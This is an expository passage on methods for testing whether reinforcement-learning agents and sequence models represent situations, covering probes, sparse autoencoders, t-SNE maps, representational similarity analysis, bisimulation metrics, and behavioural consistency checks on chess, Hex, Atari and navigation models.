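Ordinary probing can find only what researchers thought to label. If AlphaZero represented a kind of position that chess players have no name for, McGrath and colleagues' list would not have included it. Schut and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for directions in AlphaZero's hidden activity without using human labels, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They used AlphaZero's training history to help select complex positions, and looked for sparse directions, which involve only a few of the numbers in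 a layer.

The researchers kept a direction only if its concept was teachable (another AI agent could learn it) and new compared with human games. Teachability is a stronger requirement than decodability, because a direction that reflected an irrelevant detail of the board would give a student nothing useful to learn. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied example positions to test whether people can understand and apply the concepts. Like most probes, though, the method could find only concepts that correspond to linear directions.

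More recent work often uses *sparse autoencoders*. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) explains that networks tend to pack many features into the same units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features. It converts hidden activity $h$ into a code $z$ in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs $h$ from the code. Ideally, each entry in $z$ is active only in one recognisable kind of situation.

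*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to agents that play the Game of Hidden Rules. Training minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert D(z)-h\rVert^2+\beta\lVert z\rVert_1+\alpha\lVert G(z)-\ell\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors in $D(z)$, the reconstruction of $h$. The second is the sum of the entries in $z$, which keeps most of them at or near zero. In the third, $\ell$ is the list of the agent's scores for its possible actions, and $G(z)$ is a linear prediction of those scores from $z$. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ weight the second and third terms, respectively, and $\alpha$ was 0.1.

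The third term encourages the code to keep information related to the agent's choices, which partly answers the objection that an agent may not use what a probe finds. The term also makes the result harder to interpret. If an entry in the code predicts an action, that is partly because the autoencoder was trained to make it do so, and the agent's own network may not separate that information in the same way.

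Researchers also have to decide what each entry stands for, usually by looking at the moments when it is most active. As with saliency maps, a few striking examples can suggest a pattern that does not hold in other cases. An entry that seems to represent "the pedestrian is about to cross" might respond to anyone standing near a kerb. To find out, researchers would have to label new episodes from the ground-truth state and check whether the entry's activity differs between pedestrians about to cross and those only standing there.

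## Testing whether different inputs share a representation

A probe can succeed even if a network has no shared representation of a situation. Suppose one unit in a driving network responds to pedestrians who approach by day, and another to pedestrians who approach by night. A linear probe can add the two units together and detect every approaching pedestrian, although the day and night scenes produce entirely different activity. Salfinger wanted to know whether different inputs that show the same state of affairs lead to the same representation. To find out, researchers have to compare the activity the inputs produce.

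### Maps of DQN's hidden activity

The earliest comparisons were visual. Mnih and colleagues published maps of DQN's hidden activity in 2015, made with t-SNE, the method later used to produce the coloured clusters for the Capture the Flag agent. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (*Graying the black box*, 2016) made more detailed maps for Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded the last hidden layer's activity in 120,000 states of each game and plotted each state as a point. They coloured the points by features such as the ball's position and worked out what the states in each cluster had in common.

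In Breakout, the clusters differed in where the ball was, which way it was moving, and whether the agent had finished its tunnel through the bricks. One cluster came from a bug in the emulator that sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is fully open. The agent's value estimates for these states were as high as for states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the representation depends on the dynamics of the game and not only on the pixels. But the ball is visible above the bricks in either case, so the network may only have learned that a ball in that part of the screen leads to a high score.

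Seaquest is a better example of similar images that show different situations. The player's submarine has to surface when its oxygen runs low. Surfacing with a rescued diver on board refills the tank, while surfacing without one loses a life, and the two cases differ by only a few pixels on the screen. The map separated states with a diver from states without one, and the agent had learned not to surface fully without one. It had not learned much else about divers. Having one on board did not raise its value estimates, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

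The same map also separated states by the number of digits in the score. When the score went from three digits to four, the next state landed in a different region, although an extra digit doesn't change what the submarine should do. Zahavy and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Breakout, where only the score distinguishes the second wall of bricks from the first. The best agents of the time scored about 450 points, just above the 448 points for clearing the first wall. The researchers recommended removing the score from the input.

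### Similar meaning or similar pixels

Most Atari games use the same scenery every time, so two frames that show the same situation usually look alike. In Pacman, for example, the states in a cluster shared a pattern of remaining bricks and a location in the maze. A network would group these states together whether it represented the situation or only compressed the image.

*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) raises this objection to both earlier studies. The experiments use Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels, so the same situation can appear with different backgrounds and layouts. In one game, Ninja, the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the right end of the level.

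A t-SNE map of an ordinary agent had no clear clusters, but they appeared when Zhang and colleagues added a module and trained it together with the agent. The module reduces the agent's hidden activity to two numbers, assigns each state to one of eight clusters, and feeds the cluster's number back into the policy. Its training also indirectly pulls states in the same cluster closer together. The clusters therefore show what an agent can learn with this extra training, but they are weak evidence about ordinary agents.

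The clusters seem to group states by more than their pixels. One Ninja cluster contained states in which the agent walks along a ledge before jumping to a higher one, and another contained states before it jumps to a ledge at the same height or lower. Fifteen people watched clips grouped by cluster and rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently the clips in each cluster showed the same skill. The average rating was between 4.10 and 4.30 in each of three games. However, a skill is something the agent does, so the network may have grouped these states by what the agent was about to do rather than by the situation it was in.

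The clusters also showed a mistake by the agent. Its states fell into the cluster for approaching the mushroom once the wall at the end of the level was in view, even if the mushroom was not. In one episode where only the wall was visible, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time while its states stayed in that cluster. This resembles the behavior of the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level.

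t-SNE itself adds to the difficulty. It calculates how close each pair of states is in the hidden activity, as a share $p_{ij}$ of the total closeness of all pairs, and does the same for their positions on the map, $q_{ij}$. It then moves the points to make the two sets of numbers as similar as possible, by minimising:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The penalty is large when two close neighbours end up far apart, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small. Errors in the distances between states that were originally far apart add much less to it. A t-SNE map is therefore a fairly good guide to which states are neighbours, but the distance between two clusters means little, and one cluster can split into several. In the Procgen study, the eight clusters split into many small ones on a t-SNE map. The method also starts from random positions,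 so different runs can produce different maps. Zhang and colleagues got a drastically different map when they removed half of their nearly 25,000 states, and another when they changed the random seed.

### Matched pairs

A more reliable approach is to choose pairs of inputs in advance and measure the distance between the two inputs in each pair, using the full hidden activity. Some pairs should show the same situation with very different pixels, and others different situations with nearly identical pixels. Researchers can easily make both kinds in a simulator, by rendering the same street at noon and at midnight, or by moving a pedestrian slightly and changing nothing else.

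Suppose a driving network has a hidden layer of only two units, which produce the following activity:

| Scene | Hidden activity |
|---|---|
| Approaching by day | (1.0, 0.2) |
| Approaching by night | (0.9, 0.4) |
| Leaving by day | (0.1, 0.2) |

The distance between the two approaching scenes is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}=0.22$, and the distance between approaching and leaving by day is $\sqrt{0.9^2+0^2}=0.9$. Changing the situation moves the activity four times as far as changing day to night, although nightfall alters almost every pixel and the pedestrian's position alters only a few.

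Both distances are necessary because a collapsed network that produced (0.5, 0.5) for every scene would be perfectly invariant between day and night, but it would also fail to distinguish approaching from leaving. The two distances must be compared with each other because their sizes depend on the scale of the activity. If all the activity in the example were a hundred times smaller, day and night would be 0.0022 apart, but approaching and leaving would be 0.009 apart, so the network would be no more invariant than before.

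Even both distances together are not enough, because a pedestrian who is approaching and one who is leaving call for different actions. A network that produced (1, 0) whenever the car should brake and (0, 1) whenever it should drive would do perfectly on both pairs. The test therefore needs some pairs that have the same best action but show different situations, such as approaching and crossing:

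| Pair | Network that represents pixels | Collapsed network | Network that represents only the best action | Network that represents the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching by day, approaching by night | Far apart | Identical | Identical | Close |
| Approaching by day, leaving by day | Close | Identical | Far apart | Far apart |
| Approaching by day, crossing by day | Close | Identical | Identical | Far apart |

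In this table, approaching and crossing are different situations, as they are under bisimulation. Their action values already differ, so comparing them can't show whether a DQN network represents anything beyond those values. To test that, researchers would need pairs with the same action values but different futures.

The pairs with nearly identical pixels also need a control. If a pedestrian steps from the pavement onto the road, the hidden activity may change because she has crossed the kerb or just because she has moved. Researchers could compare this change with the change caused by a step of the same length along the pavement. If both steps change the activity by the same amount, the network is sensitive to her position but not especially to the kerb.

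If the distance between the activity two inputs produce is exactly zero, the agent can't respond to them differently. *Learning What to Attend to* (Albers, 2020) gives the example of a firefighting robot that maps "smoke above blue house" and "smoke above orange house" to the same activity. The colour of the house then can't affect what the robot does, because the later layers receive the same numbers in both cases. But if the two houses produce different activity, the later layers may still discard the difference.

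### Probes tested in a new condition

A layer can therefore fail the distance test even though it represents the situation the same way by day and by night. One network might have one unit for approaching pedestrians and another for brightness. A second network might have separate units for pedestrians who approach by day and by night.

| Scene | Network with a brightness unit | Network with separate day and night units |
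|---|---|---|
| Approaching by day | (1, 5) | (1, 0) |
| Leaving by day | (0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Approaching by night | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Leaving by night | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both networks fail the distance test. In the network with a brightness unit, the two approaching scenes are 5 apart, while the daytime approaching and leaving scenes are 1 apart. In the other network, these distances are 1.4 and 1. An ordinary linear probe fitted to all four scenes would succeed on both networks, so it couldn't distinguish them either.

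Researchers can distinguish the two networks with a *cross-condition probe*, which they fit only to day scenes and test only on night scenes. In the day scenes, the second number is constant in both networks, so the probe can use only the first. At night, the first number still identifies approaching pedestrians in the network with a brightness unit. In the network with separate units, the first number is 0 in both night scenes, so the probe can do no better than chance.

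A failed transfer could also mean that the network can't detect the pedestrian in the dark, which would be an error of perception. To check this, researchers can fit another probe to some of the night scenes and test it on the rest. If that probe succeeds and the one from the day scenes fails, the network has the information at night but encodes it differently. The best action could be a confound here too. A probe fitted to distinguish approaching pedestrians from leaving ones may have learned to detect that the car is about to brake, and this could easily transfer from day to night. A probe that distinguishes approaching pedestrians from crossing ones would avoid the problem.

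Neuroscientists ask a similar question about the brain. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* describes an experiment with objects that had positions on two different graphs with a shared structure. It relied on repetition suppression, in which a brain area tends to respond less when something it represents comes up again. When the experiment switched from an object on one graph to an object on the other, the response in the medial prefrontal cortex depended on how close their positions were in the shared structure. The area apparently represented this structure separately from the objects.

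Successful transfer shows that two conditions share a code, but not that the policy uses it. One way to test whether it does is to swap activity between inputs and see whether the action changes.

### Comparing all pairs at once

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) extends the comparison from a few chosen pairs to every pair in a set of inputs. Researchers calculate how much the hidden activity differs between the two inputs in each pair, do the same for another description of the inputs, and correlate the two lists. Because the method compares only dissimilarities, the hidden layer and the other description can have different sizes. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values.

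For the three scenes above, the dissimilarities might be as follows, with invented values for the pixels and 0 or 1 for the same or a different situation:

| Pair | Hidden activity | Pixels | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching by day, approaching by night | 0.22 | 60 | 0 |
| Approaching by day, leaving by day | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Approaching by night, leaving by day | 0.82 | 61 | 1 |

The hidden activity has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the situation and −0.5 with the pixels. A real analysis would use thousands of pairs.

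In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) applied RSA to DQN in a study of the human brain. Six people each spent 4.5 hours in a brain scanner playing Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders. The researchers then fed the frames from these games to DQN networks that had learned to play on their own, to compare the networks' hidden activity with the players' brain activity. The networks had four hidden layers, the first three made up of image filters.

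In Pong, they labelled six features in each frame: the positions of the two paddles and the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity. They left out comparisons between frames from the same day because those frames might be similar for reasons unrelated to the game.

| Comparison in Pong | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pixels and labelled features | 0.058 |
| First hidden layer and pixels | 0.9 |
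| Third hidden layer and labelled features | 0.53 |
| Fourth hidden layer and labelled features | 0.55 |

In the first layer, frames were about as similar to one another as they were on screen. By the third, frames tended to produce similar activity when the ball and paddles were in similar places and the ball was moving similarly. In Space Invaders, too, the correlation with the pixels fell from 0.91 in the first layer to −0.16 in the last. In Enduro, a driving game, all four layers were similar to one another. Cross and colleagues compared DQN with several other models, including a network trained to reconstruct images, but not with an untrained DQN, so it is unclear how much of the pattern in Pong came from training and how much from the architecture.

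The Pong result concerns perception more than comprehension, because all six features describe where things are and how they move. Suppose the ball is about to hit the edge of the paddle in one frame and pass just beyond it in another. The six features are almost identical, so this analysis would favour a network with almost identical activity for both frames, even though the player is about to lose a point in only one. Researchers could test whether the network represents this difference by adding a second description of each frame, such as whether the ball is on course to miss the paddle.

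### Sky colours and invaders

Cross and colleagues also looked for invariance to nuisance features in the other two games. In Enduro, the player drives through changing weather and from day into night, which alters the colours on the screen dramatically. In Space Invaders, the screen gets darker as the player shoots more of the invaders. To check whether these features matter for the task, the researchers calculated their *mutual information* with the players' movements to the left and right:

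$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero if knowing $X$ reveals nothing about $Y$, and it gets larger the more $X$ reveals.

| Feature | Mutual information with players' movements | Mutual information with the main pattern of variation in the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and time of day in Enduro | 0 | 1.70 |
| Number of invaders in Space Invaders | 0.07 | 1.52 |

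The main pattern in the pixels almost completely determined the weather and time of day, given that the maximum possible information about them was 1.81. The players' steering was unrelated to them.

The researchers then calculated how much information each of the 64 filters in DQN's third layer carried about these features, and how well each filter predicted activity in different parts of the brain. Filters with less information about the nuisance features were relatively better at predicting activity in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps link vision to action. Among brain regions, early visual areas had the lowest invariance scores in both games. Cross and colleagues note that most of DQN's filters still carried information about the nuisance features, and that DQN performs badly when things like contrast change in ways it didn't encounter in training.

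Keeping this information may not be a flaw in DQN. Cross and colleagues judged features by whether they affect the player's movements, which is close to the coarse definition of a situation by its best action. Bisimulation also takes future rewards into account. In Enduro, the player has to pass 200 cars before the first day ends, so the sky partly indicates how much time is left. The same stretch of road may call for the same steering at noon and just before the deadline, but the two cases have different futures. Similarly, the number of invaders is the number of targets left, and the last one speeds up, an exception that Cross and colleagues mention. A strict test of invariance should vary a feature that has no effect on the future, such as a sky colour that is set arbitrarily.

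The study includes what is effectively a natural matched pair. Once a player has passed enough cars in Enduro, flags appear on the scoreboard, and the game gives no more reward until the next day. The road looks the same as before, but DQN's predicted reward dropped to zero. This made the value estimates useless for the brain study, so the researchers pasted a fixed scoreboard into every frame. The drop is some evidence that DQN represents situations, because its output changed when a few pixels signalled a real change in what would follow. However, DQN could have simply associated the flags with no reward.

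### Hidden distances and the bisimulation metric

In a small enough environment, researchers can calculate the bisimulation metric exactly. *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations* (Albers, Suau and Oliehoek, 2021) does this for an agent on a 3 by 3 grid. The agent can move forward or rotate, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. Its input contains its position, its orientation and an irrelevant feature that takes one of five values at random. Each combination of position and orientation therefore has five versions, which are bisimilar.

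For every pair of states $s_i$ and $s_j$, the researchers measured the distance $d_E$ between the hidden activity $z_i$ and $z_j$ that they produce, and correlated it with the bisimulation distance $d_B$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(d_E(z_i,z_j)-\bar d_E\big)\big(d_B(s_i,s_j)-\bar d_B\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\big(d_E(z_i,z_j)-\bar d_E\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\big(d_B(s_i,s_j)-\bar d_B\big)^2}}$$

Here $\bar d_E$ and $\bar d_B$ are the average distances. Albers and colleagues consider a representation ideal if $r$ is 1. They also calculated the correlation with differences in optimal action values, to see whether the network grouped states by value instead.

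Training went through three overlapping phases. At first, the network separated states by reward. States that led straight to the goal formed a cluster, and as training continued, states one step further away split off too. The distances between hidden representations then became more similar to the bisimulation metric. Finally, the network grouped states more and more by their action values. By the time it had settled on the best policy, the correlation with the action values was close to 1. The correlation with the bisimulation metric had fallen again, and it never reached 1 in any experiment. Training was similar in three other small environments, one of which the agent could only partly observe.

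This order makes sense for DQN, because its training rewards only accurate action values, not keeping other distinctions. How closely its representation matched the bisimulation metric also depended on the encoding of the irrelevant feature. With large hidden layers, the match was best when the feature ranged from 0 to 1 and worst when it ranged from 0 to 4, which made the inputs for bisimilar states differ more. A large network could learn the correct values for each version of a state without grouping them together.

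Albers and colleagues then tested whether a better match is useful by adding a training objective that pushes the hidden distances towards the bisimulation metric. With 10 hidden units and the feature ranging from 0 to 4, this raised the final correlation from 0.11 to 0.98. They then drew 1,000 new values of the irrelevant feature from ranges up to 1,000 times as wide as in training, and counted how often each network still chose the best action. The extra objective generally helped when the range was somewhat wider than in training but hurt when it was extremely wide.

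A representation can have a correlation of 0.98 and still depend somewhat on the irrelevant feature. The same is true in the crosswalk example. If nightfall makes no difference to rewards or to what pedestrians do, the bisimulation distances for its three pairs are 0, 0.75 and 0.75, and their correlation with the hidden distances is 0.99, even though day and night are still 0.22 apart. An extreme value of the irrelevant feature can turn a small dependence into a large shift in the activity. In the ideal representation for the grid world, states with the same best action are on average 0.141 apart, and states with different best actions are 0.144 apart, so a shift can easily move a state close to others that need a different action. In a representation based on action values, these averages are 0.175 and 0.333, which leaves a much larger margin.

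In another test, the researchers changed what the actions did. They kept each network's hidden layer fixed and retrained only its output layer, so the network had to rely on the distinctions it had already learned. Networks closer to the bisimulation metric tended to learn the new action values more accurately than networks that had grouped states by their old action values. The extra objective helped all networks except those with very small hidden layers. These results support the argument that fine distinctions make a representation easier to reuse, but they come from an environment small enough to list every state.

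### Invariance under visual distraction

Researchers can't compute exact bisimulation distances for images of realistic scenes, but they can create inputs that they know to be bisimilar. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated robots that learn to walk, balance or turn objects. The researchers placed photographs, videos or random noise behind the robot, or added random numbers to its sensor readings. None of these distractions affects the robot or its reward, so two inputs with the same robot pose and different distractions show the same situation. The experiments covered 370 combinations of task and distraction.

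For each input, they sampled others with the same underlying state and different distractions, and measured the average distance between their encodings, $\mathrm{Pos}$. They also measured the average distance $\mathrm{Neg}$ between inputs drawn at random from the agent's experience. From these they calculated a *denoising factor*:

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}$$

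The denoising factor is 1 if the distractions have no effect on the encoding and 0 if they change it as much as everything else that varies between random inputs. If $\mathrm{Pos}$ is 0.22 and $\mathrm{Neg}$ is 0.9, as for the first two pairs in the crosswalk example, the factor is about 0.6. Dividing by $\mathrm{Pos} + \mathrm{Neg}$ prevents a network from improving its score by shrinking all its activity.

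Random inputs are much easier to tell apart than nearly identical ones. Two random moments of a drive usually differ in many ways, and most moments have no pedestrian near a crosswalk. Suppose the encodings of random moments are 2 apart on average, and those of day and night versions of the same scene are 0.1 apart. The denoising factor is then 1.9/2.1, or about 0.9, whether or not the network distinguishes a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk from one leaving it. A high denoising factor is therefore good evidence of invariance but poor evidence that a network is sensitive to small changes that matter.

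Luo and colleagues used the measure to compare five methods that train encodings to match behavioural metrics, including DBC, with two that do not. One of those two, DeepMDP, trains the encoder to predict the reward and its own next encoding. DBC consistently performed worst. One metric method did best with images and another with sensor readings, but DeepMDP and even plain reinforcement learning were strong competitors. Adding layer normalisation, which keeps a layer's activity on a standard scale, raised DeepMDP's score on a difficult turning task from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. SimSR, the best metric method for sensor readings, scored 885 on that task without layer normalisation and 917 with it.

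These methods combine several training objectives, so a high denoising factor may not be due to the metric. Luo and colleagues therefore trained separate encoders on the metric objective alone, on six tasks with sensor readings, using data from an agent that the encoders did not influence. These encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next encoding. One likely reason is that random noise is unpredictable, so an encoding that keeps it is harder to predict. Video is largely predictable from one frame to the next, so this explanation would apply less well to video backgrounds.

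Another possible reason is that all five methods use on-policy metrics, which can separate bisimilar inputs if the policy acts differently in them, as with the faulty controller that braked only for red coats. Luo and colleagues show that this can happen even if the policy is optimal. For example, a robot might choose between two equally good actions based on the background, and those actions might earn their rewards at different times.

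The choice of distraction also affects how demanding the test is. Earlier studies usually put greyscale videos in the background, but Luo and colleagues found that tasks were little harder with these videos than with a plain background, even for agents with no special training. Random noise in every background pixel made the tasks much harder. Scoring well in front of a greyscale video is therefore weak evidence of invariance.

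## Inferring situation knowledge from behaviour

Behavioural tests need only an agent's inputs and outputs. Comparing hidden activity requires access to the network, which researchers often lack, and does not show what the agent can do with the distinctions its network makes.

Behavioural tests are better at revealing differences than similarities in how an agent represents situations. If a driving network always brakes in one scene and drives on in another, it must distinguish the two somewhere between input and output. But taking the same action in two scenes doesn't prove that it represents them the same way. A network may brake for both approaching and crossing pedestrians while representing them differently. No behavioural test could distinguish two networks that give the same output for every possible input, even if one calculates where the pedestrian is heading and the other has memorised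 every scene. A test can still measure more than a single action, for example by including value estimates, long series of moves or responses to new goals, since it is harder for an agent to get all of these right by accident.

### Consistency checks on chess programs

Nobody knows the correct evaluation of most chess positions, but in some cases anyone who knows the rules can see that two positions must have the same one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to find errors in programs that play better than any human. Their general rule is:

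$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;Q\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the program and $P$ is a relation between inputs, such as "one board is the mirror image of the other". $Q$ is the relation that must then hold between the corresponding outputs, such as "the evaluations are equal". If $P$ holds and $Q$ doesn't, at least one output is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does. It evaluates a position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). They checked four rules:

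- *Board transformations*: without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- *Position mirroring*: swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move changes nothing.
- *Forced moves*: if a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
- *Recommended moves*: playing the move that the program considers best should leave its evaluation roughly the same.

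The table gives the share of positions in which the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

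Large violations were rare but still occurred in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended. The rates also depend on how positions are chosen. With a deeper search setting, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of transformed boards, while a genetic algorithm that evolved positions to maximise the difference found them in up to 0.2%.

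Much of the invariance behind the near-perfect mirroring score probably comes from the input format, because programs of this type show their network the board from the viewpoint of the player to move. This format does not help with rotations, and the rotated boards were random pawnless positions that would rarely have appeared in Leela's training.

Search also hides some of the network's inconsistency. When Leela evaluated only one position, in effect using the network without search, 3.2% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.5. With the standard 400 positions, the figure was 0.03%. Part of this gap arises because the network alone recommends worse moves, and an evaluation ought to change after a bad move. Still, checks meant to study a network's representation should be run without search.

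A program that evaluated every position as 0 would pass all four checks, as a collapsed network would. Two positions can also have equal evaluations without being the same situation. For example, when a player in check has only one legal move, making that move changes the situation but not the value of the position. And even when Leela evaluates a board and its rotation equally, its hidden activity for the two may have nothing in common.

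### Probes and behaviour in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested the same concepts with both probes and behaviour in an AlphaZero agent for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One pattern players learn early is the *bridge*, in which two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the connection is safe.

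The researchers chose nine such concepts. Seven help a player connect pieces, and the other two, dead cells and captured cells, mark places where a move would be wasted. For each concept they generated 2,500 boards, with and without the pattern, and fitted linear probes to every layer at 21 points in training. As a control, they rearranged the cells with a fixed shuffle, which preserved the information on the board but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They scored the probes by the difference in accuracy between the original and shuffled boards.

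The behavioural tests used boards on which the agent would win if it completed the pattern correctly and lose if it didn't. In the bridge test, White played into one of the two empty cells, and Black had to take the other. In the tests for dead and captured cells, the agent played on against itself and passed if it never filled the useless cell.

By the end of training, the behavioural tests and the probes mostly agreed. The agent used all seven connecting concepts to win, and probes could detect them. It did worse on dead and captured cells in both kinds of test, wasting a move in about a quarter of the behavioural ones. The methods disagreed on *ladders*, which are races along the edge of the board. Probes detected ladders easily, but this was poor evidence about the agent because they did so on the shuffled boards too, perhaps since there are few places a ladder can be.

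The methods also showed improvement at different points in training. With search, the agent began to pass more behavioural tests about halfway through. The network's own choice of moves and the probe accuracy began to improve later, although all the measures levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues suggest that search finds a concept by trying out moves, and that the network then learns it because it is trained to match the search's choices.

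Halfway through training, the agent could therefore defend a bridge even though probes found little sign of bridges in its network. Late in training, it would make the same move on the same board, but its network would represent the pattern. The network may have represented bridges earlier in a form that linear probes couldn't read. But the agent also behaved differently with and without search, and this difference supports the same conclusion as the probe results.

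Passing these tests doesn't establish that the agent has nine separate concepts. Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could pass every test of a connecting pattern by interrupting a chain that is about to win the game for the opponent. Failing a test doesn't prove that the agent lacks the concept either. A move into a dead cell does no harm if the game is already decided, so an agent could represent the cell as dead and still play there. Lovering and colleagues also did not check whether the agent mishandled a pattern on the same boards where the network failed to represent it.

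### Same state, same continuations

A longer series of outputs can reveal more than a single move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in two tests of sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, rather than agents trained by reward. The tests apply when the sequences come from a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The *compression* test checks whether a model allows exactly the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether the continuations it allows differ when two sequences lead to different states. Both tests use the equivalence of histories described earlier, but compare legal continuations instead of rewards.

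The usual test checks whether the model's next prediction is legal, but a model with no knowledge of the situation can pass it. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its move is legal in more than 99% of states. Only continuations long enough to fill a column would reveal that the model lacks this information.

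To measure distinction, the researchers take two states and find the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not the second. Suppose a driver can go north and then east from one intersection, but only north and then west from another. "North" is legal at both, so the shortest continuation that separates them is "north, east". Let $B_W$ be the set of these shortest continuations in the real world, and $D_W$ the set of all continuations, of any length, that are legal from the first state only. $B_m$ and $D_m$ are the corresponding sets according to the model. Then:

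$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B_W\cap D_m|}{|B_W|}\qquad\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D_W|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. For compression there are no real differences, so the model scores 1 if it treats the two sequences alike and 0 if any continuation separates them. A continuation counts as legal for the model if the model gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

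The main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe for current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
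| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

A probe could read the current intersection from the first model's activity 91% of the time, but two routes to the same place led to the same predictions only 10% of the time. The model's activity encoded the location, yet its predictions usually still depended on the route. The random-walk model could distinguish places almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests, so success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the other.

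These scores depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model accepted nearly everything, so its compression rose to 0.99 but its recall fell to 0.11. A more basic objection is that a model trained on shortest routes has little reason to predict a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it could fail these tests even with a perfect map.

The detour experiment is a good reply to this objection. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the models' turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns at random reduced the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half its turns were replaced. In Othello, a model trained on championship games scored 0 on compression, while one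 trained on random legal games scored 0.98, and only the second could handle unexpected moves.

Researchers could adapt the tests to an agent by bringing it to the same state through different histories and comparing its behaviour over many later steps. In Breakout, for example, they could remove the same bricks in a different order. The comparison would be harder to interpret than with a sequence model, because an agent may never choose an action that it represents as possible.

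### What a network learns next

We can also learn more from a network's behaviour by training it on a few examples of something new. How it extends those examples to new inputs shows which inputs it treats as alike. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this test an *inductive bias probe*, though it doesn't read hidden activity.

Suppose researchers assign 1 to "approaching" and "leaving" and 0 to "crossing", and train a driving network to output these labels on a handful of daytime scenes. They then test it on night scenes. They repeat this many times from the original network, each time assigning 0 or 1 to the states at random, so that the labels don't always coincide with something the network already computes, such as whether to brake. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state for input $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's output after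 learning from dataset $D$. There are two scores:

$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs that lead to the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs that lead to different states. A collapsed network, which responds to every input in the same way, would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. Even a network that had learned the states perfectly would score only about 0.5 on D-IB, because different states often get the same random label.

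Vafa and colleagues again tested sequence models, including one that predicted planetary orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between data sets. In Othello, the models tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same legal next moves, even when the pieces differed. This resembles a driving network that merges approaching and crossing because both call for braking. Models with better scores also did better at learning new tasks that depended on the state.

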